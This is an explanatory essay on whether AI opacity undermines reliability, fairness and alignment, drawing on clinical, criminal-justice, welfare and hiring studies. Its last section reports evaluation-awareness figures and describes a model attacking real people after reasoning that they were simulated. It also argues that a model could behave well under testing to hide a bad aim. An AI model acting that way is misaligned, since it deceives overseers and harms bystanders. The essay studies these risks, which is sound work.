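A doctor usually sees one prediction at a time and has to decide whether to trust it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

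The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, while the other 231 saw only its predictions, according to The Hospitalist. On their own, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

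Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, mention that the heat maps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in people over 80. To use this clue, a clinician would have had to notice the low bone density, connect it with age and conclude that the model was using age as a substitute for evidence of pneumonia. Orgad and colleagues write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. A warning that the model expects pneumonia in everyone over 80 might have worked much better, but the experiment didn't include one.

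The wider evidence that explanations improve clinicians' decisions is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Methods that highlight parts of an image tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that use similar cases or medical concepts looked more promising in several studies. An explanation that makes doctors trust a model more without helping them spot its errors could worsen their decisions.

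### A blind audit of 32 stroke models

A thorough search from the outside might reveal faults that explanations often miss. Liu and Yang (November 2026) tested this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained models on 25 facts about each patient to predict death within six months and, separately, death or dependency on others at six months. They used four methods for each outcome: logistic regression, an additive model, a large set of decision trees and a neural network. All eight models were about equally accurate, with the neural networks slightly behind, much as Rudin would expect with noisy medical data.

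Liu and Yang kept the eight clean models and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

They measured the flaws in log-odds, the scale on which such models usually add up their evidence. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In one neural network, the flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds of death for every woman with hemianopia, the loss of half the field of vision. For a woman whose risk should have been 60%, the calculation is:

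$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405 \qquad 0.405 - 1 = -0.595 \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{0.595}} \approx 0.36$$

The flawed model would put her risk at 36%, and a doctor who relied on it might treat her case as much less urgent. The flaw affected 8% of the patients in the training data.

The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could invent patients, submit them to a model and see the predictions, but it could not see the weights. It was told which three kinds of problem to look for, but not that anyone had planted them. It audited each model three times, typically in about 16 minutes, and a program checked its reports against rules that Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand.

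It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression in which the flaw was the smallest of the reversals. Since the three audits of each model always agreed, the result is better counted as flaws found in 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

A short program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. The comparison favoured the program, because they knew which three kinds of flaw they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, finding these flaws required neither a frontier AI system nor access to the weights.

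The larger weakness of GPT-6 Astra's audits was how many other problems it reported. Liu and Yang checked all 1,132 reports against the models, and the table shows the results.

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 434 |
| Present in the model, but below the size that Liu and Yang had set as worth reporting | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
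| Not found in the model | 164 |
| Impossible to check | 43 |

60% of the checkable reports failed the check, although most of those described something that was there. Many of these were tiny steps in models built from decision trees, which produce steps by design. When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it listed the flaw first in all but one case, so a reader in a hurry would have seen it. It did worse on clean models, reporting at least one fault in 21 of 24 audits. In 11 of those, the program could not find the fault at the top of the list anywhere in the model.

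GPT-6 Astra's medical findings were also unreliable. It picked out 601 surprising relationships in the clean models, such as two conditions that seemed to be more dangerous together, but only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of facts. It had described the models accurately, but the models had learned a lot of noise.

Seeing the weights made little difference in the one comparison Liu and Yang tried. For the two clean neural networks, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the predictions when it could only query them, and 95.1% when it also had the weights. Liu and Yang never gave it the weights of a network with a planted flaw, though they did something similar in an earlier study with simulated patients, *Computation, not weight access* (2026). In that study, GPT-6 Astra had a tool for running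 calculations and found the planted pattern in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did as well from predictions alone as from the weights. Without the tool, it could read the weights of networks that had 353 of them but became unreliable at 3,457.

Other researchers have had some success with weights alone. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks for planning radiotherapy, with no tools, and it named the planted flaw in 16 of 18. For models this small, though, questioning the model patiently seems to reveal just as much as reading its weights.

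The result may not carry over to larger systems. Of the 25 inputs to the stroke models, 21 are yes-or-no facts, so a program can quickly check all 210 pairs of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. The flaws planted in the stroke models were also large, and the prompt said what kinds to look for. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites a much less encouraging result for language models. An AI auditor flagged only 56.2% of its audits of models that people had fine-tuned to misbehave, even though it could see the fine-tuning data and query both the original and fine-tuned versions of each model.

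### Why language models make things up

Hallucinations are the best-known reliability problem of language models. Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability research will reveal the cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the way developers train and score models already explains much of the problem.

Kalai and colleagues begin with facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it cannot work out a birthday it has hardly seen. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model fresh from its first stage of training will get such facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of all the birthdays.

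Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, the same guess earns $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

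If they are right, opacity does not cause hallucinations, and making the weights readable would not stop developers from rewarding guesses. But examining a model's internals can show when it is guessing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that made it decline by default to answer questions about people. Features that responded to familiar names switched this default off. The model seemed to hallucinate when a name was familiar but it had learned little else about the person. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names themselves, the model invented facts about someone who didn't exist.

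Researchers have since used such internal signals to detect false statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso and colleagues trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations as a model wrote them. On a model with 70 billion weights, the probe gave an invented item a higher score than a real one 90% of the time. The figure was 71% for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire used probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims. With the probes still running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original.

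These results are some of the best evidence that access to a model's internals can improve reliability, because the researchers studied errors the models made naturally rather than planted ones. But they don't refute Kalai and colleagues. A model's activations can contain a signal of doubt even when it states a guess confidently, because its training rewarded confident guesses. Users can also catch many hallucinations without internal access by looking up the claims. Probes take less time and money, which matters when a model writes thousands of claims that nobody will check.

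### How much opacity contributes

The evidence partly supports the claim that opacity conceals faults. Saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues identify the cues that the X-ray networks wrongly relied on, and probes detect hallucinations that sampling misses. But external tests and queries have revealed many faults on their own, and clinicians who saw heat maps still followed a biased model.

There is less evidence that opacity blocks repair. The pneumonia researchers could have repaired the network without understanding how it worked, and better data would have prevented the worst shortcuts in the X-ray networks. For prediction models like these, the claim is mostly speculative, although the New York manhole project shows that a readable model can help people find errors in their data. The claim has partial support for hallucinations, since Goodfire used internal signals to reduce them,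 but so far on a model much smaller than the leading ones.

Lack of explanations seems to affect reliability less than one might expect. Seeing a good model's explanations improved clinicians' performance by at most a point or two, and seeing a bad model's explanations did not keep them from being misled. These results only partly support the claim that better explanations would make clinicians' decisions more reliable.

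Opacity most clearly affects assurance, the ability to verify that a model is reliable. In the pneumonia project, researchers rejected their most accurate model because they couldn't establish what it had learned, and chose one they could read and correct. This effect is therefore well supported for models with a few dozen inputs. Querying a model doesn't fully solve the problem even at that size, because an auditor that reports faults in nearly every clean model can't certify that any model is clean. Assurance matters more for large language models, but the claim that reading their weights would provide it is still speculative, because nobody can yet read them well enough to try.

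## Whether opacity makes decisions unfair or impossible to contest

A lender can wrong an applicant even if its model is usually right. The model may treat her worse because of her race or sex, or the lender may reject her without telling her why. People blame opacity for both wrongs, but the two claims need different evidence. Opacity contributes to discrimination only if letting people see inside the model would reduce it. The claim about unexplained rejections doesn't require showing this, because withholding reasons is already a wrong if the law entitles the applicant to them.

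### COMPAS and a rule with two facts

The usual example of a discriminatory black box is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the company Equivant owns COMPAS, which scores each defendant from 1 to 10 using 137 questions put to them.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the risk scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to have received a low-risk rating.

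ProPublica found this disparity without seeing COMPAS's formula, because it needed only the scores and what happened afterwards. Secrecy probably didn't cause the disparity either. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) built a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* adds that the two were also almost identical in their bias, even though anyone can read the simple formula.

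Part of the explanation is arithmetic. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) found that a given COMPAS score meant about the same for both races, in that similar shares of Black and white defendants with that score went on to reoffend. Many people would call that fair. But if the two groups reoffend at different rates overall, an imperfect score with this property cannot also make both kinds of mistake equally common in each group. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and $t$ the share of reoffenders whom the score rates high-risk. The share of harmless people it wrongly rates high-risk is then

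$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times t$$

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people rated high-risk reoffend, and 60% of those who reoffend were rated high-risk. If half of one group reoffends, the score wrongly rates 40% of its members who do not reoffend as high-risk. If 30% of the other group reoffends, the figure is 17%. Publishing the formula would not change this difference. Someone has to decide whether equal accuracy or equal rates of wrongful high-risk ratings matter more, and whether arrests, which partly reflect where the police look, are a fair measure of crime.

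Equivant did not publish the formula for COMPAS, which made it harder to find out whether race itself affected the scores. ProPublica concluded that it did, even after allowing for sex and criminal history, but its method assumed linearity. Outsiders later had to reconstruct part of the formula, and they found signs that the score did not depend linearly on age, contrary to the published description. If they are right, ProPublica's conclusion doesn't follow.

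### A model that predicted the wrong thing

Developers sometimes leave race out of the data to prevent discrimination. The developer of a widely used US health-care algorithm did this, but the algorithm was still biased against Black patients. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme that provided dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records.

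The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of patients put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much patients would cost, although the programme was for those with the greatest needs. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost on average about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and differences in how doctors treated them. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore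 understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

The developer confirmed the problem on its own records of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with a combination of cost and health, without changing the inputs or the training procedure, and the measured bias fell by 84%.

Nobody had to interpret the algorithm's calculations to find the fault or fix it. The researchers did need to know what the algorithm predicted and to have medical records to check it against. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, outsiders rarely get either and can usually only guess why a commercial algorithm treats groups differently. Secrecy could therefore have hidden the cause, but inscrutability played no part. The developer already knew that the algorithm predicted cost, as did much of the industry, which considered cost a reasonable target.

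Doctors made the final decisions about many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from among those with similar scores.

### Amsterdam's readable model

If opacity were the main cause of discrimination, a readable model should discriminate much less. Amsterdam tested this with Smart Check, a readable model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm had been central to a scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of benefits fraud.

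For its welfare fraud algorithm, Amsterdam chose an additive model with 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. The city then gave its code, documents and test results to journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The table shows how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

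| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners on the first three measures and Dutch citizens on the last, where a larger share of the Dutch citizens it flagged were flagged wrongly. The city decided to equalise the second measure because needless investigations are stressful and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

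The city retrained the model on past cases, giving more weight to suspicious Western applicants and blameless non-Western ones. This removed most of the gap on the earlier applications. But when the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but not noticeably more justified ones. The city abandoned it in November 2023.

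The training data were one likely source of trouble. They came from past investigations, so they could contain the caseworkers' prejudices, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. That might explain why the model flagged too many people, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversal of the bias, even though it could read the model.

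Amsterdam did better than other authorities by checking its model for bias. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Both could have compared outcomes between groups without understanding how their models worked.

### Race in an X-ray

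Amsterdam could at least list its model's 15 inputs, but a medical scan has no column for race that a developer could delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could learn to identify patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally assume don't show it. Given one X-ray from a patient of a particular race and one from a patient of a different race, the networks would give the first a higher score for that race 91% to 99% of the time. The figure was 87% to 96% for chest CT scans and 81% for mammograms.

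Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks did this, but they never identified the cue. Body mass index alone gave only 55% on the same measure, where guessing gives 50%, and patients' diagnoses gave at most 61%. The networks still worked when the researchers removed bone density information, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with all of it. They even worked on images filtered until a person could no longer make out any anatomy.

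The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, did worse at other hospitals, and seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients. But *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone.

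Gichoya and colleagues had full access to their networks and still couldn't explain how the networks detected race. However, a network that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. Earlier research had compared X-ray models' errors between groups and found that the models wrongly labelled Black and female patients healthy more often than other patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest race detection as a possible reason, but they didn't test this. Opacity may make such disparities harder to fix, because nobody can remove the cue the networks use to detect race without first finding it. But nobody has yet done so and shown that diagnoses become fairer.

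### Repairing bias from the inside

The best evidence that access to a model's internals can reduce discrimination comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They used 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four wordings of an instruction not to discriminate.

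This instruction worked with short prompts but failed when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap between the interview rates of Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps reached 12 points across the models and settings they tested, and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were the cause, but deleting them made little difference.

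Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the researchers asked for reasoning first, then returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested only one version of a prompt could easily have missed gaps that another version would produce.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. They first ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged its activations for Black and white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ that roughly represents race. They also calculated $b$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model produced a new list of activations $v$, they replaced it with

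$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far the activations point in the race direction. If white names averaged 4 and Black names 2, for example, the edit would set the value to 3 for every candidate. The researchers made this edit for both race and gender, at every layer and for every token.

This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only hint of race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, a clue that deleting names would not remove. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

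Nobody had deliberately trained these biases into the models, but the experiment was a simulation without detailed job descriptions or real employers. Karvonen and Marks compared the edit with prompts but not with retraining, which might also have worked. They found the bias by querying the models, and looking inside helped them only to repair it. For the repair, they needed to know where the models represented race, but not how the models used it. The edit requires access to a model's weights, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot make it.

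### Biases missing from the stated reasons

The reasoning that a language model writes before answering can leave out a bias that affected the answer. In the hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and they found no mention of either in its reasoning.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step automatic search for biases of this kind.

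1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests facts that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the fact and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both. If the fact doesn't matter, its decisions should flip about equally often in each direction, so a clear imbalance is evidence of bias.
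4. Another language model reads the stated reasoning wherever the decision flipped, and the search discards any fact that the reasoning cites more than 30% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models from 2025, which made decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. The hidden biases they found ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender biases favoured women, and the racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Three models also favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone.

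In one example, two loan applications had identical finances but differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of its debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

The search needs no access to the weights. Unlike the explanation methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, it also doesn't depend on an inspector who already suspects a particular bias. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the search detected 34 of 40 cases. It can miss any bias that the first language model doesn't suggest, and some apparent biases may come from other differences between the two versions. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether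 or not it is unfair. Newer models may behave differently.

### Auditing machines and auditing people

In the 2018 article *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that discrimination can be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a biased person, who is often the alternative. A manager who rejects a candidate may lie about the reason or not know it, and nobody can repeat the interview with only the candidate's race changed. Developers have to choose the training data and the outcome to predict explicitly, and an investigator can rerun the finished model on as many altered applications as necessary. The argument depends on laws that make companies keep records and let investigators see them.

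The evidence since then mostly supports this. No researcher could ask a loan officer to judge 2,500 pairs of nearly identical applications, and no hospital could reduce its doctors' bias by 84% by changing one definition. Amsterdam's human caseworkers were biased too, and wrongly investigated women more often than men. But the argument has a limit, because the hiring experiments show that a language model may pass an audit with one prompt and discriminate with a slightly different one.

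### What the law requires

A company can audit its model thoroughly and still give rejected applicants no reasons for its decisions. US law has forbidden this in lending since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how each one counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore lawfully use a black box model to refuse credit only if it can extract accurate reasons from the model.

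The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers more than credit, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them without human involvement. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

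In February 2025, the Court explained what the right includes in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting", and that it claimed anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was owed a better answer. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough.

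The CJEU decided that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

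Dun & Bradstreet's score was opaque because the company withheld information about it. Nothing in the case suggests that the company couldn't understand the score itself. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court tolerated similar secrecy in a more serious setting, criminal sentencing. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, with written warnings about their limits, although neither the judge nor the defendant could see how the developer calculated them.

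Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to many decisions that people make with the help of AI. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and entitles those affected to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date originally set in the Act. But the EU has agreed to postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

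### A refusal with and without reasons

Suppose a bank rejects Ana's loan application and says only that it did not meet the bank's criteria. She can't tell whether the bank made a mistake or discriminated against her, or what to do before she applies again.

Now suppose the bank uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 100. It compares Ana's points for each fact with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. The official commentary on the US rules accepts this method.

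| Fact | Ana's record | Ana's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Time in current job | 1 year | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Time with the bank | 9 years | 33 | 30 | None |
| Total | | 70 | 101 | |

The bank tells Ana that her debt payments are too high for her income and that she has missed two payments. She has never missed a payment, and discovers that the credit agency has confused her with someone else. Correcting the record raises her score for payment history from 10 points to 30, and her total to 90. She then pays off a credit card, which lowers her debt payments to 35% of her income and earns her another 12 points. With 102 points, she gets the loan.

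The reasons let Ana challenge errors in the bank's information about her and change the circumstances that counted against her. They would also help her notice discrimination. If the bank had named her postcode as a main reason, she could ask whether it was using her postcode as a substitute for her ethnicity.

### When an explanation made afterwards is enough

If the bank used a neural network instead, there would be no separate points to compare. The bank would need a post hoc explanation, which should satisfy the law only if it is true of the decision about Ana. An explanation from a simple model that imitates the network could easily fail that test, for the reasons Rudin gives.

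A better method is to run the network again with some of Ana's facts changed. If it approves her with no missed payments and with debt payments at 35% of her income, the bank can truthfully tell her so. The CJEU thought similar information could be appropriate, so this could well satisfy the GDPR if the bank also explains which data it used. It may also satisfy the US rule, though that rule requires the main reasons for the refusal, which are not always the changes that would reverse it.

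The bank still has to choose which changes to report. Perhaps the network would also have approved Ana if she had lived on another street. The bank might not know this because it never tried changing her address, or it might know and prefer to tell her about her debts. If the network has 20 or 30 inputs, a regulator can require the bank to test them all, separately and in pairs. The main remaining problem is then whether the bank reports the results honestly, which is harder to check when the model is inscrutable, but still possible.

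If the bank instead gives a language model Ana's whole application, including a letter in her own words, there is no complete list of facts to vary, and her tone or grammar might affect the decision. The bank could send her the model's stated reasoning, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that this can omit what changed the decision. An applicant who received Claude Sonnet 4's remarks about debt and income could not have known from them that a sentence about religion had mattered. In such cases, even an honest lender may be unable to give accurate reasons because the model is inscrutable, whether or not anything is kept secret.

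### Proving fault after an injury

People who suffer physical harm face a related difficulty, because they usually have to prove what went wrong to get compensation. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of legal claim, in which a victim may have to prove that someone was careless, that a product was defective, or only that a dangerous activity caused the injury. The last is the easiest to prove, but the victim must still connect the injury to the activity.

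The researchers, who mostly work for the European Commission, considered imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They argue that an expert could struggle to prove that there was a defect or that it caused the injury, even if the company handed over its documents, training data and logs. They give four reasons: models are opaque, they learn correlations rather than causes, they behave unpredictably in new situations, and they may keep learning after they are sold.

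The EU has since dealt with part of this problem without making any model easier to understand. A revised directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a claim is likely to be right but too technically complex to prove, a court can presume the defect or its link to the injury, and the company then has to show otherwise. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone unfairly refused a job or a loan by a model. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that might have helped them.

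### Grading the two claims

The bias came from unequal rates of arrest, from a target that used cost as a measure of need, or from past decisions. Models that anyone could read had it too, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that opacity is the main source of discrimination. The claim that opacity conceals discrimination has partial support. In the health-care case, secrecy could easily have hidden the cause, and language models' stated reasoning did hide their biases from anyone who relied on it. But in nearly every case, people found the disparity by comparing outputs, and where they didn't find it, as in Rotterdam, nobody had looked for it.

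The claim that opacity blocks the repair of biased models is also partly supported, mainly because Karvonen and Marks reduced bias where prompts had failed. For medical scans, the claim remains speculative. The claim that opacity keeps accident victims from proving their cases is also speculative, since the evidence for it consists of hypothetical accidents.

There is good evidence that opacity denies people reasons for decisions about them. The Austrian customer was entitled to an explanation and didn't get one, which wronged her whether or not the refusal was correct. Secrecy was to blame in her case. Inscrutability is less to blame where a lender can test every input, and more to blame where a language model reads free text, although the evidence for the latter is only partial because it comes from experiments rather than from real applicants.

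## Whether opacity makes misaligned models harder to detect and correct

Researchers usually uncover discrimination by comparing a model's outputs for different people. Checking outputs may not reveal misalignment, because a misaligned model could behave well whenever someone is checking. Amodei's case for interpretability relies heavily on this possibility. If he is right, opacity matters more for misalignment than for lending or medicine, where testers don't have to worry that a scoring model will behave differently during a test.

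### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

The argument has four steps. In it, a model's "aim" means an outcome that the model's choices tend to bring about across many situations, whether or not the model wants anything.

1. Training selects for behaviour. The error formula compares a model's outputs with the desired ones and has no term for why the model produced them.
2. Different aims can produce the same behaviour in tests. A model that aims to give true answers and one that aims to give answers its graders like will behave identically for as long as the graders are right.
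3. A model that recognises a test may act differently there. If developers would remove its aim on discovering it, behaving well in tests helps to preserve that aim.
4. The outputs of tests therefore cannot rule out a bad aim.

Few people dispute the first two steps, which resemble the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image networks.

The third step used to be mostly hypothetical, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes this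 figure from the model's system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with each model.

How much this weakens testing depends on how reliably a model recognises tests. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in a share $m$ of the situations it takes to be real, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and always behaves well in those. Its chance of passing $n$ separate tests is

$$\left(1 - (1 - r)\,m\right)^n$$

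If $m$ is 10% and the model recognises no tests, it has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 of them. If it recognises 95% of tests, that chance rises to 78%. A thousand tests would still catch it more than 99% of the time, but no number of tests would catch a model that recognised every one. So the fourth step is strictly true only for a model that recognises every test. If a model recognises only some, developers need many more tests, and those tests need to be hard to tell from real use.

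A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real life as a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

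This incident complicates the third step, which assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse, or at least to have used its suspicion as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. Tests can therefore reveal misalignment in models that suspect a test, but good behaviour from such a model is much less informative than bad behaviour.

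Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that test outputs are not enough to establish alignment. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. But interpretability could be necessary and still not be sufficient. Developers also have other evidence, such as the training data, the reasoning a model writes down and records of what it does in real use. Experiments are needed to find out whether examining a model's internals adds anything to this evidence.

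### Four teams and one hidden aim

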